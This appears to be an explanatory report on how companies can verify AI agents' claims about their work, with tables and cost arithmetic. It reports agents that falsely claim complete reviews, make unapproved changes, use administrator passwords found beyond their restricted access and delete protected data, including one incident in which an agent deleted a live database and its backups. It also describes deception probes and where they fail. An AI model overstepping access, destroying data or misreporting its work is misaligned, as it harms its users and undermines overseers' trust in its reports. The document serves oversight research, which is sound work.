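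Kim, Miao and Liu did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors with the tool or how often its links were correct. A model chooses the links, so it could mark a change as tested when no test covered it. They therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records available. Their automatic capture can also miss some tool calls, so they treat the full transcript as authoritative.

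Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, measured how well an AI system can judge whether evidence supports a claim. Of 2,335 claims with known answers, the system flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 that lacked clear support, but also 295 of the 900 that were supported. A supported claim was therefore about 5.8 times as likely to pass as one without clear support. The claims came from collections for checking public and scientific statements. A second model may do worse on agents' reports, where model judges have been too lenient and may share the agent's errors.

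### Planted items

A company can test the claim "I reviewed all 240 files" by planting defects in some of them. In OverclaimBench, agents were about 46 times as likely to report a planted defect when they had received the relevant lines as when they had not, so reporting one is strong evidence that the agent received those lines.

Finding a planted defect is better evidence that the agent read that file than that it read the others. Suppose a company plants four defects at random and requires an agent to find at least three. At the OverclaimBench rates, an agent that read everything would pass 87% of the time, and one that read half the files would pass 21% of the time. Planting more defects would better distinguish the two agents, but someone has to remove every defect before release. The agent must also have no access to the project's recent history, where the planted changes would stand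 out.

Similarly, Kaya and colleagues marked every fiftieth database row to detect when an agent had destroyed protected data. A missing marked row is strong evidence of damage, but agents can destroy data without deleting one. In one task, they deleted orders in 19 of 612 runs while leaving every marked row intact.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, on examples of honest and deceptive statements to detect deception from the numbers a model computes as it writes. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of falsehood also detected false statements that models made about themselves. One model had a hidden goal and denied it. In conversations with users on an "enterprise" tier, the probes flagged 94% of these false denials and 2% of honest answers, so a false denial was 47 times as likely to be flagged as an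 honest answer.

On the "free" tier, the same probes caught only 2% of the denials, no better than their false-alarm rate. The model may have treated its denial as true in that setting, but a company that saw only the scores couldn't tell whether it had. The probes also did poorly on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63.

Probes are least useful when a model believes its own false statement. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a knowingly deceptive model with one that produced sincere-sounding justifications. In one part of the network, the detection rate was 96% for the deceptive model and 21% for the other, lower than the 33% for an honest model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes respond to the intent to deceive rather than to a statement's content, and recommends different probes for different kinds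 of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) extends this approach to agents' reports, with separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

A low probe score is not evidence that a backup exists, because the agent may sincerely but mistakenly believe it made one. A high score is still a good reason to run a check that takes more work. Most companies can't get these scores, though, because only the developer, or a company running an open-weight model itself, can see the model's internal activity.

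### People checking agents' work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. Ten of the twelve completed answers to a question about aquarium prices were wrong. In six cases the agent had estimated a price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. One participant ordering a pizza believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart, though a look in the cart would have shown within seconds that it held only two.

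The second study compared ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which could explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked each requirement to the relevant part of the record. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the standard display, a difference too small to be meaningful with 12 participants. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the standard display.

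The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants accepted all 24 correct answers, whereas they had rejected two with the old one. They also accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers, so their approval had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2, barely higher than that of an agent's own claim of a complete review in OverclaimBench.

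A better display can help people find facts. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested eight people on questions about what an agent had done, and they answered 93% correctly with a new viewer and 80% with an existing one, though one unusually low score on the existing viewer widened the gap. Participants also didn't have to judge whether the agent's work was right. A human spot check will be more useful if the company gives the person a specific question and access to the outcome, such as the cart or the database, instead of asking whether a long record looks reasonable.

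### The database migration, claim by claim

| Claim | Evidence that would suffice | Evidence that would only seem to | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I backed up the database" | A restored copy whose contents match counts taken before the run | A success message or a file of plausible size | That the file will still restore in six months |
| "Ran the migration" | The new columns, with correct data in them | The command in the agent's log | Who ran it, if several users share an account |
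| "All tests pass" | A clean run of the original tests on the release version | Test output pasted into the report | That the code has no faults outside the tests |
| "I touched no other tables" | No changes to other tables on an isolated copy, and none in a complete record of writes to the live database | No mention of other tables in the log | That the agent never read them or used an unrecorded route |

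One restored copy can help check all four claims. The company restores the backup on an isolated machine and compares its row counts with those taken before the run. It then hashes every table, runs the agent's migration script and hashes them again. No customers are using this copy, so the script caused any differences in other tables, including deletions that spread automatically from one table to another. Finally, the company runs the original tests against the migrated copy.

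The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents a database's default access, more than half of the permanent losses involved only a backup table stored beside the original. They also describe an April 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent deleted the storage volume holding both the live database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own separate backups.

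Testing the script on a copy shows what the script does, but the agent may have run other commands on the live database. To check the agent's claim that "I touched no other tables", the company also needs the live database's record of writes for the whole time the agent had access. The agent should have an account that nobody else uses, so that engineers can tell its changes from those of customers. The agent must also be unable to switch off the recording. Kaya and colleagues switched off MySQL's change log while they loaded their test data, and an agent with administrator rights could do the same.

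Restricting the agent's account helps, but it doesn't prove that the agent did no damage. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed original rows in 21 of 432 runs with default access and in the same number with a restricted account, which could delete rows but not drop tables. Across all the restricted runs, agents came across an administrator's password in 106 and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the task was to change a table's structure, which is what a migration does. These were small models, and stronger ones may behave differently. A migration account should have write access only to the tables in the plan, and the agent should have no way to find another password.

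Even with all these precautions, the company can't prove the sentence as the agent wrote it. "Touched" could include reading, which leaves no change to find. The database can log reads too, but on a busy system that takes a lot of storage and may slow everything down. A write made with someone else's password would appear under the wrong name. The company can establish only that the database recorded no writes to other tables from the agent's account. An agent's report should claim no more than that, and the company should deny the agent access to any table that nobody may read.

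### Raising the requirement with the stakes

A check is worth its price if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is false, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that 5% of an agent's backup claims are false, that there is a 1% chance of needing a given backup, and that having none would then cost $300,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × 0.01 × $300,000 = $150, so a $60 restore test is worth running every time. If a false claim to have reworded an error message would cost $20 to put right, the expected loss is $1 and even a $5 check is too expensive.

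Irreversible actions need stronger evidence because L is larger, and they need it earlier. If a migration will delete the old columns, the restore test has to succeed before the deletion, and someone other than the agent should give permission to proceed. Some actions are reversible only briefly. Kaya and colleagues note that the ClickHouse database can, by default, restore a dropped table for 480 seconds after the drop, so a check that finishes in five minutes can prevent a loss that a nightly check would only discover. After the PocketOS incident, the hosting provider changed its system to delay deletions, which can be easier than gathering more evidence.

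For low-stakes work, random audits can replace checking every report. Suppose a company's agents send 200 low-stakes reports a week, 5% of them false, and the company thoroughly checks a random 10%. It has a 64% chance of finding at least one false report in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. If 60 audits in a row find no false reports, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the reports are false. The company should choose which reports to audit after the agents have finished, and if an audit finds a serious error, it should check every recent claim of the same type.

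One clean audit proves little, because an agent that causes damage on some runs of a task may not do so on the run being audited. Khurdi ran each task many times and found that no model caused damage on every run of a task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the development tests, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, and at that rate an auditor would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Auditing some reports also doesn't catch false claims in the others. A company can learn from an audit that its agents' backup claims are usually true, but a customer whose backup doesn't exist still loses the data.

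### When checking costs more than the work saves

Checking this evidence could take longer than doing the job by hand, a risk Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge when an agent's records are hard to read. Participants in their third study spent almost four minutes on each answer and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. A company that relied on this kind of review would pay for skilled staff and get weak evidence.

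Much of that cost comes from having people read transcripts, and automatic checks can replace most of that reading. The checks take time to build but are reusable. Suppose an agent saves an engineer three hours on each migration. If the restored-copy test takes ten hours to set up and 20 minutes to run each time, the company starts saving time overall with the fourth migration. It would want some of these safeguards for human engineers anyway, since people also make bad backups.

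The objection is right about unusual tasks that an expert could check only by redoing them. If a company needs a careful legal reading of one contract and a mistake would be expensive, an agent's unsupported statement that it read the contract carefully doesn't save the company any work. The company should have a lawyer read the contract, and use the agent's version only as a list of points to consider.
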